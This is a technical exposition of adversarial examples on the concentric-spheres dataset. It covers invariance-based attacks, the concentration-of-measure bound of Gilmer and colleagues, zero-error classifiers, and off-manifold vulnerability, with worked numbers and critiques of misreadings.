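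The 90-unit network in *Adversarial Attack Type I* must also make errors on the outer sphere under the rule about coefficients, because at least ten of its 100 coefficients are zero.

### When the true class changes and the output does not

A model that ignores part of the input can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An input that exploits it is an invariance-based adversarial example, whereas the usual kind of adversarial example changes the model's answer when the correct answer stays the same.

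On the spheres, the two kinds of change are easy to separate because only a change in length can alter a point's class. Jacobsen and colleagues tested a classifier that computes the length from all the coordinates except the last. It reached perfect accuracy on random test points, but an attacker can move any inner point to the outer sphere by increasing only the last coordinate, without changing the classifier's output.

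In a follow-up, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used the original radii of 1.0 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, with a classifier that ignores ten coordinates. They set its threshold using a finite training set and attacked it in two ways:

- They started from a point on the outer sphere and shrank its 490 visible coordinates until their combined length was below the threshold. They then increased the ten hidden coordinates to keep the point on the outer sphere. The true class is still "outer", but the classifier's answer changes to "inner".
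- They started from a point on the inner sphere, left the visible coordinates alone and increased the hidden ones until the point reached the outer sphere. The true class changes to "outer", but the classifier still answers "inner".

The usual attack can't succeed on the inner sphere, because the visible part of an inner point is never longer than 1, which is below the threshold. The invariance attack can't succeed from the outer sphere for the same reason. A researcher who tried only one of the attacks would therefore find one of the two spheres completely safe.

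The two attacks differ only in the sphere they start from. Both lead to the same error set, the outer points with too much of their length in the hidden coordinates. With a threshold of 1.15, the probability that a random outer point is in this set is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$.

These changes are large, however. With the same threshold, the attacker has to move a typical outer point by about 0.44 and a typical inner point by about 0.70, while the spheres are only 0.3 apart. If the attacker moves the inner point by the shortest route, 0.3 straight outwards, the visible coordinates grow too, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. The example proves that a nearly perfect classifier can miss a change of class, but only when the point moves in an unusual direction.

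Jacobsen and colleagues designed that classifier to have a blind spot, but in the 2018 paper they had also found one in a network they trained normally on spheres in 100 dimensions. The network was invertible, so it turned each input into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. It used only a few of those numbers to classify the input. They combined those few numbers from one point with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new input that was guaranteed to receive the first point's output. The network had classified all 100,000 test points correctly, but in a plane through one of these constructed inputs, they could move points a long way, from the inner sphere to the outer one at radius 10, without changing the network's answer.

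A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, did not have this problem in the same plane. The network contained the information about the point's length, but the output didn't depend on it. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this to the cross-entropy loss, which does not train the network to use other features once a few are enough to predict the label.

They illustrated the point by adding a pixel to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The pixel's position revealed the correct digit. A standard image network made no errors on the training images with this pixel, but misclassified 74% of test images without it. It had learned a rule based on the pixel, which worked perfectly until the distribution changed. They also developed a loss that penalises a network for leaving useful information unused. This loss reduced their invertible network's error rate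 on images without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

### Too much robustness

Training a model to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. This resistance has to have a limit, because a model that gives the same answer for every change of up to 0.3 to a point on the inner sphere also gives that answer for the nearest point on the outer sphere, where it is wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that some defences had already passed this limit on MNIST. For 87% of the test images, one model was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). But a change of that size can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered pixels by no more than this amount and asked people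 what digit they saw. When the changes were made by hand, people switched to a different digit for 88% of the images, and the model agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. With an automated method, which changed people's answers less often, the agreement was 60%.

Human judgements of altered digits can be ambiguous, but *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found a similar effect where an algorithm supplies the correct answer. It examined networks that learn to solve problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Some of the networks had extra training to ignore changes that leave the solution the same. Across 1,000 pairs of graphs with different solutions, only the ordinary network responded to the difference in 179 to 354 pairs, depending on the model and training run,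 and only the network with extra training responded in 6 to 16 pairs.

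## Why must even a tiny error set lie close to almost every input?

On a sphere in 500 dimensions, any region that covers 1% of the surface lies within about 0.1 of a typical point, whatever its shape. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to derive a limit on the distance to the nearest error, $d(E)$, for every classifier of the concentric spheres. The proof uses only the size of the error set and the geometry of the sphere, and nothing about neural networks or training.

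The theorem covers the inner sphere, which has radius 1, so $\mu(E)$ now means the share of that sphere that the model misclassifies. The same result holds on the outer sphere with every distance multiplied by 1.3.

### Most of the surface is near the equator

Any point on the unit sphere can serve as the north pole if we rotate the coordinates so that $x_1$ is the height above the equator. The squares of a random point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/500. The height therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. In $n$ dimensions it is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

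The heights also closely follow a normal distribution. The slice of the sphere at height $h$ is itself a sphere, one dimension lower, with radius $\sqrt{1-h^2}$. At a height of 0.2, this radius is only 2% smaller than at the equator, but the slice shrinks in hundreds of dimensions, so there is only about 1/25,000 as much surface at that height as at the equator. The exact density of heights is proportional to $(1-h^2)^{(n-3)/2}$, which for large $n$ is very close to the normal curve $e^{-nh^2/2}$. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, notes that two statisticians looked for this result in Poincaré's writings without success and found it in a 1914 book by Borel, in connection with the kinetic theory of gases.

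In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies at heights between −0.09 and 0.09. In three dimensions, the same band holds only 9%. The choice of pole was arbitrary, so most of the surface lies near any given equator.

A spherical cap is the part of the sphere above some fixed height. In 500 dimensions, the edge of a cap that holds 1% of the surface must be at a height of 0.104, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator. That edge is only 6 degrees from the equator, where most of the points are.

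| Dimensions | Angle between the equator and the edge of a 1% cap | Average distance from a random point to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88° | 1.25 |
| 3 | 79° | 1.19 |
| 10 | 43° | 0.73 |
| 100 | 13° | 0.23 |
| 500 | 6° | 0.10 |

The cap covers the same share of the surface in every row. In two or three dimensions, rare errors are far from most points, as intuition suggests, but this gradually stops being true as dimensions are added.

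### No shape stays farther away than a cap

A model's errors need not form a cap. They might form thin strips, or thousands of separate patches. The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere shows that any such arrangement would bring the errors closer to the other points. Let $E_t$ be the set of all points within distance $t$ of $E$, and let $C$ be a cap with the same share of the surface as $E$. Then

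$$\mu(E_t) \ge \mu(C_t) \quad \text{for every } t > 0 .$$

This is related to the familiar fact that a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes that fact as intuitive but famously hard to prove. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces take the place of caps when the points are normally distributed.

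The spherical version of the inequality is usually named after Paul Lévy. In *The dimension of almost spherical sections of convex bodies* (1977), Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman credited the first general proof to E. Schmidt and gave a simpler one. They needed the inequality to study slices through high-dimensional convex bodies, and Gilmer and colleagues took it from their paper.

Textbooks often state the consequences only for sets that cover at least half the sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* does this just before it gives the bound for accurate classifiers, whose error sets are much smaller. A short argument connects the two cases. In *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) proved that if a set covers at least half the sphere, at most a share $\tfrac12 e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the surface lies farther than $t$ from it.

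Suppose that at least half the sphere is farther than $t$ from every error. Expanding that region by $t$ covers almost the whole sphere without reaching any errors, so the errors must all lie in the remainder, which is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the sphere. For $n = 500$ and $t = 0.2$, this is about 2.3 in 100,000. If a model misclassifies a larger share of the sphere than this, more than half of all points lie within 0.2 of an error.

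### Deriving the bound

Gilmer and colleagues state their result, Theorem 5.1, in terms of the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, $p = 1 - \mu(E)$. For $p$ of at least one half,

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal value falls with probability $p$. The $O$ means that the bound holds up to some constant factor. The constant turns out to be 1, to a close approximation, and the derivation takes four steps.

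**Replace the error set with a cap.** The share of points farther than $t$ from an error is $1 - \mu(E_t)$, and adding up this share over all distances gives the average distance:

$$d(E) = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - \mu(E_t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The isoperimetric inequality implies that, for every distance $t$, the share of points farther than $t$ from the error set $E$ is at most the share farther than $t$ from a cap $C$ of the same size. The average distance to the set therefore satisfies $d(E) \le d(C)$.

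To find the edge of the cap, suppose it consists of all points with height $x_1$ at least $a/\sqrt{n}$. Since $\sqrt{n}\,x_1$ is roughly standard normal, the cap's share of the surface is about $1 - \Phi(a)$. Setting this equal to $\mu(E)$ gives $a = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same height for a plane that cuts a given share off a solid ball.

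The shortest path into the cap from a point below its edge runs due north. Near the equator, the surface is almost parallel to the polar axis, so the distance to the edge is almost exactly the difference in height, $a/\sqrt{n} - x_1$.

**Take the average.** The heights average to zero, which leaves

$$d(E) \le d(C) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The last step ignores a small correction because it gives points inside the cap a negative distance, when their distance is actually zero. In 500 dimensions, the correction is less than 0.0002 at an error rate of 1%. It matters only for very inaccurate models. When the errors fill half the sphere, the formula gives an average distance of zero, but the true average is about 0.018. The published Theorem 5.1 includes this case and is slightly wrong there.

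The proof sketch in the paper's appendix also has two slips. It sets $a = \Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))$, which is negative for any model with accuracy above 50%, though the main text has the correct expression. The sketch also multiplies the difference in height by $\sqrt{2}$, which would put a typical point 0.147 from a 1% cap instead of 0.104. Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points, measured their distances to actual caps and found that the formula without $\sqrt{2}$ matched closely. Neither slip affects the theorem, since the $O$ allows for any constant factor.

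### The cost of a little more distance

The table gives the bound for 500 dimensions. Its last column comes from solving the inequality of Aubrun and colleagues for $t$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln(1/2\mu)/n}$, where $\mu$ is short for $\mu(E)$. This column doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error (approximate) | Distance within which at least half of all points must have an error (strict) |
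|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The strict column matters because normal approximations can be badly wrong about rare events, as the central-limit estimates for the quadratic network were. Here the approximation is good, and using the exact distribution of heights only changes the average distance at one error in a billion from 0.268 to 0.266.

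Moving the errors slightly farther from a typical input requires far fewer of them. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 10,000, and going from 0.21 to 0.27 requires another factor of 1,000. The area of a cap falls roughly as $e^{-nt^2/2}$ when its edge moves up to height $t$, so the logarithm of the error rate falls roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. At a distance of around 0.2, each further 0.01 cuts the largest permitted error rate to about a third.

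Each point on the inner sphere is 0.3 away from the outer sphere. For the nearest error on the inner sphere to be that far away on average, a model would need an error rate below about 6 in a trillion. Confirming such a rate by random testing would take around 500 billion test points without a mistake.

The bound also implies that a model whose average distance to the nearest error is at least 0.27 can't have an error rate above one in a billion. An attack can't establish that the average distance is this large, though, because it can only overestimate the distance.

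For a fixed error rate, the limit on the distance to an error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. This helps explain why the ReLU network's measured distance fell from about 0.7 in 100 dimensions to 0.18 in 500. If the 100-dimensional network's errors were as far away as the geometry allows, its error rate was about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. At the same error rate, the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.33. On that assumption, most of the drop is due to geometry, and the rest comes from a higher error rate, from errors that lie closer to inputs than the geometry requires, or both.

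### From the average to almost every point

On this sphere, the distance to the nearest error is close to its average at most points. Moving a point changes this distance by at most the distance moved. Aubrun and colleagues proved that, in high dimensions, any quantity with this property is nearly constant over most of the sphere. The share of the sphere where it differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. In 500 dimensions, fewer than 0.4% of points have a distance to the nearest error that is more than 0.15 above or below the average.

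This explains why the distances Gilmer and colleagues measured for an eight-layer ReLU network and a quadratic network hardly varied between inputs.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any model with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, at least 46% of points are within 0.10 of an error. That minimum rises to 85% within 0.15, 98% within 0.20 and more than 99.9% within 0.25.

This growth is fast but easy to overstate. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies the cap argument to the concentric spheres and estimates that expanding a cap by ε multiplies its share of the surface by $(1+\varepsilon)^n$. For an ε of 0.05 in 500 dimensions, the estimate gives a factor of 39 billion, but the share of a 1% cap grows only about elevenfold. The estimate fits only far smaller caps.

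The same inequality also implies that, at an error rate of 1%, at least 97% of misclassified points lie within 0.05 of a correctly classified one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most errors on the spheres are "adversarial" in this sense, including those found by ordinary random testing.

### Sixty trained networks

The theorem says how far away errors can be at most. A trained network could do much worse, for example by scattering its errors in small patches all over the sphere. To find out, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three kinds in 500 dimensions:

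- a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units
- a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units
- a ReLU network with eight layers, 2,000 hidden units and 29 million parameters

They trained four networks of each kind on each amount of data (1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or an unlimited supply), for a total of 60 networks. At several moments during training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million random points. They also estimated the average distance to an error by running the manifold attack from 100 random points, with smaller steps than before.

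The measured distances were close to the theoretical limit for all three kinds of network. Gilmer and colleagues were surprised that the eight-layer network behaved so much like the far simpler quadratic one, and took this as evidence that the decision boundaries have similar geometry.

A few networks appeared to exceed the limit, which is impossible. Averaging over only 100 starting points adds some noise, and the attack doesn't always find the nearest error. When it misses the nearest error, the measured distance is too large, so the networks may be somewhat further below the limit than they appear.

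Similar average distances are also rather weak evidence of similar boundaries, because error sets with quite different shapes can have average distances that differ by only a quarter. A quadratic network gives $x$ and $-x$ the same label, so its errors come in opposite pairs and can't form a single cap. Two opposite caps that each hold 0.5% of the sphere are about 0.080 from a typical point, compared with 0.104 for one cap that holds 1%.

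The comparison stops at error rates of about one in a million, because lower rates can't be measured with a million random points. The networks trained on 10,000 points or more eventually became too accurate to include. So the 60 networks show that trained models come close to the limit when their errors are common enough to count, at distances up to about 0.2.

### The networks that were too accurate to measure

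The ReLU network with no observed errors lies beyond that range. The 95% upper bound on its error rate on the inner sphere is 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the theorem allows an average distance of up to about 0.22, and at any lower rate it allows more. The attack found errors at 0.18.

This small gap corresponds to a large difference in error rate. If the network's errors formed a single cap at an average distance of 0.18, the cap would hold nearly 3 in 100,000 of the sphere's points. The network would then have made close to 300 mistakes in the test on 10 million inner points, but it made none. Its errors are therefore at least 90 times rarer than such a cap would produce, and they lie closer to typical points than an error set that small has to.

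The gap is larger for the quadratic network with coefficients of 0.4 and 1.2. Its error rate on the inner sphere is $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$. A cap of that size would be about 0.37 from a typical point, but the network's errors are 0.26 away.

Gilmer and colleagues write that the only way to increase robustness significantly on this dataset is to reduce the error rate. That fits the 60 networks, which were already close to the limit. It is less clearly true of these more accurate models, which could in principle increase the distance to the nearest error somewhat by having the same number of errors in different places.

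### How small an error set has to be to escape

The theorem applies only if the model makes some errors, because an empty error set has no nearest error. The bound also weakens as the error rate falls, though extremely slowly. In 500 dimensions, a model would need an error rate of about $10^{-152}$ to keep the nearest error a full radius away on average.

An error set can be so small that almost no input lies close to it. Suppose a network has a positive error rate but is wrong only on one round patch that extends 0.1 from its centre. By the area formula of Aubrun and colleagues, the patch covers less than $10^{-499}$ of the sphere, and a typical point is about 1.34 away from it. "Tiny" therefore has to mean tiny by the standards of testing, such as one in a million or one in a trillion, and not exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

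The theorem also guarantees only that a nearby error exists. An attacker still has to find it, and the proof doesn't show how long the search will take.

The theorem also doesn't explain where the errors come from. It applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a classifier deliberately made to fail on 1% of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues say that it reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make a small number of errors at all. They could partly answer the latter for the quadratic network, but had no similar explanation for the ReLU network.

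## Can a model with exactly zero error still be fooled?

A model with exactly zero error can still be fooled, but only by inputs that have probability zero under the data distribution, which in practice means inputs off the data manifold. Perfect accuracy on the spheres does not constrain how the model classifies points off them, and the nearest errors there may be very close to the data.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derived a formula that separates the two issues. Suppose an attacker can move each input by less than ε in any direction, and succeeds if the model then outputs anything other than the input's original label. The attacker's success rate is

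$$R(\varepsilon) = \mu(E) + \mathbb{P}\bigl[x \notin E \text{ and } d(x, F_x) < \varepsilon\bigr],$$

where $F_x$ is the set of all points that the model labels differently from $x$. The first term is the ordinary error rate. The second is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of a point with a different output. Perfect accuracy makes the first term zero and leaves the second free to take any value up to 1.

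### A network with no errors on the spheres

The quadratic network trained on an unlimited supply of points ended with all 500 coefficients in the correct range, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote that it had no adversarial examples. This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which places no limit on the distance to an error when the accuracy $p$ is 1, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is then infinite.

The network's zero error applies only to points on the spheres, though. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.6 and half are 1.0, which the rule allows. A typical inner point is then about 0.114 from the decision boundary, not much less than the 0.15 that an ideal boundary would give. But the boundary touches the inner sphere at every point whose nonzero coordinates are all on axes with coefficient 1.0. The tiniest push outwards from such a point changes the network's answer. Random testing would almost never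 come near one of these points.

### Errors with probability zero

"Exactly zero error" can mean that the error set is empty or that its probability is zero. Tanay and Griffin illustrated the difference with a classifier of real numbers that is wrong only on the rationals. A similar classifier for the spheres compares the input's length with 1.15 but gives the opposite answer whenever the first coordinate is rational. The points that share a given rational first coordinate form a slice of the sphere with no area, and there are only countably many such slices, so $\mu(E)$ is zero. Every point on the sphere is arbitrarily close to one of these slices, so $d(E)$ is also zero.

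Whether these errors count depends on how one measures an attack. Bungert and colleagues use the worst point within the attacker's reach, even a single isolated point, and they note that this choice can make the attacker much stronger. The essential supremum instead ignores any set of points with no volume. For the classifier above and a small ε, the attacker succeeds 100% of the time under the worst-point measure and never under the essential supremum.

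Accuracy can't distinguish this classifier from the plain length rule. Morris and Murray (2024) explain in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that even under favourable conditions, the most accurate classifier is unique only up to sets of probability zero. They also proved that classifiers optimal against an attacker approach the most accurate classifier as the attacker's reach shrinks to zero. Earlier proofs of this kind measured the volume of the region where the two disagree, which would miss a thin stray piece far from the boundary. Morris and Murray used the Hausdorff distance, a stricter measure that detects such pieces.

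An ordinary neural network can't have errors scattered like the rational numbers, because its output is continuous. If it misclassifies a point where its output is nonzero, it also misclassifies a surrounding patch with positive probability. A network with zero error can therefore be wrong only where its output is exactly zero and the label depends on how it breaks ties. For example, if a quadratic network has one coefficient of exactly $1/1.69$ and the rest are larger, its boundary touches the outer sphere at two opposite points. If the network labels ties "inner", it misclassifies those two points, which together have probability zero. But a typical outer point is about 1.8 away from them. Ties can't lie arbitrarily close to every point on the sphere unless the output is zero on the whole sphere, because a continuous function with zeros arbitrarily close to a point is also zero there.

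So if a network classifying the spheres has a true error rate of zero, it makes no errors on the manifold, except possibly at ties. In practice, the rational-number classifier would get every stored input wrong, because every number in a computer's standard format is rational.

### Inputs between the spheres

A classifier that answers "outer" whenever the input's length is more than 1.001 makes no mistakes on either sphere. But an attacker can change its answer for any inner point by moving the point outwards by slightly more than 0.001. In Bungert and colleagues' formula, the error rate is zero and the attack's success rate at an ε of 0.01 is 50%, because half the data are inner points.

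Points of length 1.002 have probability zero, so the data distribution doesn't give them a label. But they are 0.002 from the inner sphere and 0.298 from the outer one, so "inner" is the only sensible answer. A standard accuracy test never uses such points, so it can't detect a model that labels them "outer".

Moving the threshold to 1.15 removes the weakness. The length of a vector can't change by more than the distance the vector moves:

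$$\bigl|\,\|x'\|_2 - \|x\|_2\,\bigr| \le \|x' - x\|_2 .$$

An inner point that moves by less than 0.15 therefore still has a length below 1.15, and an outer point that moves by less than 0.15 still has a length above it. The classifier makes no errors on the spheres, and no change smaller than 0.15 to a point on either sphere changes its label. No classifier can guarantee this for a larger distance at every point, because the inner point $x$ and the outer point $1.3x$ are both 0.15 from $1.15x$, and whichever label $1.15x$ gets is wrong for one of them.

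Perfect accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on this dataset, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce either. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the ReLU network that had no observed errors, this time searching the space between the spheres. They started from inner points and found points labelled "outer" an average of 0.08 away, at an average distance of 1.07 from the origin. The 0.08 is about half the 0.15 that the 1.15 rule guarantees, and less than half the distance of 0.18 to an error on the sphere itself.

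They also tested the network at many other lengths, using 10,000 random points at each and the 1.15 rule as the correct answer. Accuracy rose quickly away from 1.15, and they saw no errors at lengths far enough from it. The attack still found errors at lengths as small as 0.6 and as large as 2.4, so random testing can miss errors off the manifold as well as on it.

The best boundary also depends on how one measures the attacker's changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, show that for straight-line (ℓ2) distance it is the sphere halfway between the two classes. It has a different shape for ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. With radii of 1.0 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their ℓ∞ boundary is only 0.033 from the inner sphere where the coordinate axes cross that sphere. At those points, a model with this boundary would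 be less robust to ℓ2 changes than one that uses the halfway sphere, at radius 1.15. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also claim that most of the ℓ∞ boundary approaches the inner sphere as the dimension grows. This seems to be wrong, because in a random direction the boundary stays at a radius of about 1.14.

### Many directions off the manifold

Each sphere in the original dataset is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the only way to leave it at right angles is to go straight in or straight out. When the data lie on a manifold of lower dimension, many more directions are at right angles to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the number of independent perpendicular directions the codimension, which equals the dimension of the whole space minus that of the data manifold. A 50-dimensional manifold in a 500-dimensional space has a codimension of 450.

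To withstand every change of up to ε, a model has to classify every point correctly in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension of the surrounding space, even when the manifold is a curve. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that networks learn to classify the manifold correctly without learning to classify the tube.

The experiment used two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles stayed the same, and the extra coordinates were always zero. The training set had 1,000 random points on each circle, enough to cover both densely. Across 20 retrainings, the networks still became steadily less robust as the codimension grew.

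Gradient training helps explain this result, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input coordinate it multiplies. If that coordinate is zero in every training example, the weight keeps its random initial value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. The network therefore keeps a random response to each unused direction, and an attacker can combine these responses by moving the input slightly in all the unused directions at once.

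Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circles. Most changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular. The last column of the table gives the share expected for changes in random directions.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° | Random changes within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
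| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

At a codimension of 1, the attack is clearly biased toward leaving the manifold. At 100 or more, the angles are weak evidence of any bias, because nearly every possible direction leads off the circle. The fall in robustness is better evidence for their argument than the angles are.

Adversarial training doesn't automatically solve the problem. It usually trains the model to classify correctly within a ball around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube that these balls cover approaches zero as the codimension grows. They then trained networks this way on two flat squares 2 apart, using balls of radius 1 around 450 training points. The balls covered both squares completely, but attacks with changes smaller than 1 still succeeded, and they got easier as the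 codimension increased. Using 6,498 points helped but didn't remove the problem.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450 points made no mistakes on the attacked inputs. Its geometry suits the task because moving straight off a flat square increases the distance to all the training points on that square together. By their proof, 450 points are enough to guarantee correct answers for changes of up to 0.75. The guarantee requires a training point close to every point of the manifold. On the 500-dimensional spheres that would take more than $10^{260}$ points, so the failure of nearest neighbours there doesn't contradict the proof.

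A robust boundary may also have to be more complicated than an accurate one. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, which in two dimensions are straight line segments. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated that separating two circles with radii of 1.0 and 1.3 takes 5 segments. Withstanding every change of up to 0.1 takes 8 segments, and every change of up to 0.14 takes 17.

They proved a similar result for spheres, where the minimum number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension. Their formula uses the radius at the middle of the gap, but the proof requires a slightly smaller one. With the smaller radius, a perfect boundary in 500 dimensions needs about $10^{42}$ pieces, and one that withstands changes of 0.1 needs more than $10^{181}$. These numbers don't rule out a network of ordinary size, because a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units can divide a 500-dimensional space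 into about $10^{300}$ regions.

### Keeping the changes on the manifold

If most of a network's vulnerability is off the manifold, an attack restricted to the manifold should be much less effective. To test this, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, created Squiggles, a dataset whose distribution they knew exactly. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself.

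A program turns a list of random numbers (1,200 in the main version) into 100 points along a curve, then turns those points into a 60-by-60-pixel image. It also computes the correct label from the points. An attacker who changes the numbers always gets another valid image, but changing pixels directly almost always leaves the manifold, which is the set of images the program can produce.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million images, each used once. They attacked it in both ways, recomputing the correct label after each on-manifold change. They also trained a second network on images with random noise added to the pixels, which in effect thickens the manifold to include nearby images.

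| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 98.75% |
| Standard | Pixel changes, ℓ2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Standard | Most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| With pixel noise | Pixel changes, ℓ2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

Pixel changes of size 0.15 are very hard to see, but they made the standard network misclassify 87% of images. The on-manifold attack made it misclassify about 5%, and noise training reduced the errors from pixel changes to about 7%. Kindermans and Staats describe both as reductions of around 90%.

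The two attacks can't be compared exactly, because distance in the list of numbers and distance in pixels have different units. Trying nine sizes of on-manifold attack and reporting the most harmful one partly made up for this. Larger changes weren't always more effective, because they often changed the correct label and could also make the curve easier to classify.

The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on difficult images, where a small change to the curve would create or remove a crossing. Of the images the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were very close to such a change, compared with 6% of ordinary images. Errors from pixel changes showed no such pattern and often occurred on obvious cases.

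Unlike the spheres, Squiggles has classes that touch, since a curve can change gradually until it crosses itself, so some images are hard for any classifier. The network also made measurable errors, so the experiment doesn't test a perfect model. Still, the nearest errors are usually off the manifold, as on the spheres. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the image resolution in each direction, the on-manifold attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%, while the standard network became more vulnerable to pixel changes. They don't expect noise training to work at ever higher resolutions.

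### Misreadings of the paper

Some accounts of Gilmer et al. leave out the condition that the model must make errors. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) write in their survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, that the result means "learning models are necessarily vulnerable to adversarial examples", however they are trained. The perfect quadratic network in Gilmer et al. is a counterexample.

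*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* claims that the result covers even an optimal classifier, and this claim has the same problem. The paper also notes that the error-region definition, which Gilmer and colleagues use, makes sense only for classifiers that aren't ideal. Under the prediction-change definition, the claim is trivially true, because a move of more than 0.15 can change the 1.15 rule's answer. But Gilmer and colleagues didn't prove this, and the distance doesn't shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers, but for different data.

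Some of the original wording can suggest these stronger readings. In the January 2018 abstract, Gilmer and colleagues call the vulnerability of neural networks "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed". The ReLU network in the main experiment had zero observed test error, so a reader could easily conclude that zero error leads to vulnerability too. But the theorem depends on the true error rate, which the test couldn't measure. Gilmer and colleagues also stress that the result holds "independently of the model", a phrase that is easy to remember without its accompanying condition.

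The word "tradeoff" is also misleading because it suggests sacrificing accuracy for robustness. Under the theorem, a lower error rate allows a greater distance to the nearest error.

Gilmer and colleagues were careful elsewhere to say that a large enough quadratic network does become perfect with enough data. They also wrote that a large enough network might do the same on images, and that it was unclear whether anything like the theorem would hold there.

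A reader can remember that the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors and still get the proof wrong. In a blog post about ICLR 2019, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan correctly limits the result to classifiers with "some test error", while warning that he hasn't fully read the paper. But he sketches the proof by expanding the set of correctly classified points until it covers the whole space. This would show that every error is close to a correctly classified point, which is true even if the only errors are in one tiny patch far from most of the data. The proof has to expand the error set instead, to show that most points are close to an error.

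## For which data does the argument hold?

The argument holds for any data distribution where most of the data lies close to any set of modest probability. Many distributions have this property, including the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere. For these distributions, a classifier has errors near most inputs unless its error rate is extremely low. Some related theorems also cover perfect classifiers, but their definition of failure includes correct changes of answer. They also give no useful guarantee when the classes occupy small, well-separated regions.

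### The concentration function

The proof for the sphere needs one fact about the data, which is how fast a set grows when one adds every point within a distance ε of it. The concentration function $h$ measures the slowest possible growth:

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \inf\{\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Here $\mu(A)$ is the probability of the set $A$ under the data distribution, $A_\varepsilon$ is the set of points within ε of $A$, and "inf" means the smallest value over all sets with probability at least α (or the limit, if no set reaches it). For example, on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, $h(0.01, 0.2)$ is about 0.98.

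The error set $E$ is one of the sets that the definition covers, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}[x \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of an error}] = \mu(E_\varepsilon) \ge h(\mu(E), \varepsilon).$$

This is true for any classifier, data distribution and measure of distance. It follows directly from the definition, so the only difficulty is finding how fast $h$ grows for a given kind of data.

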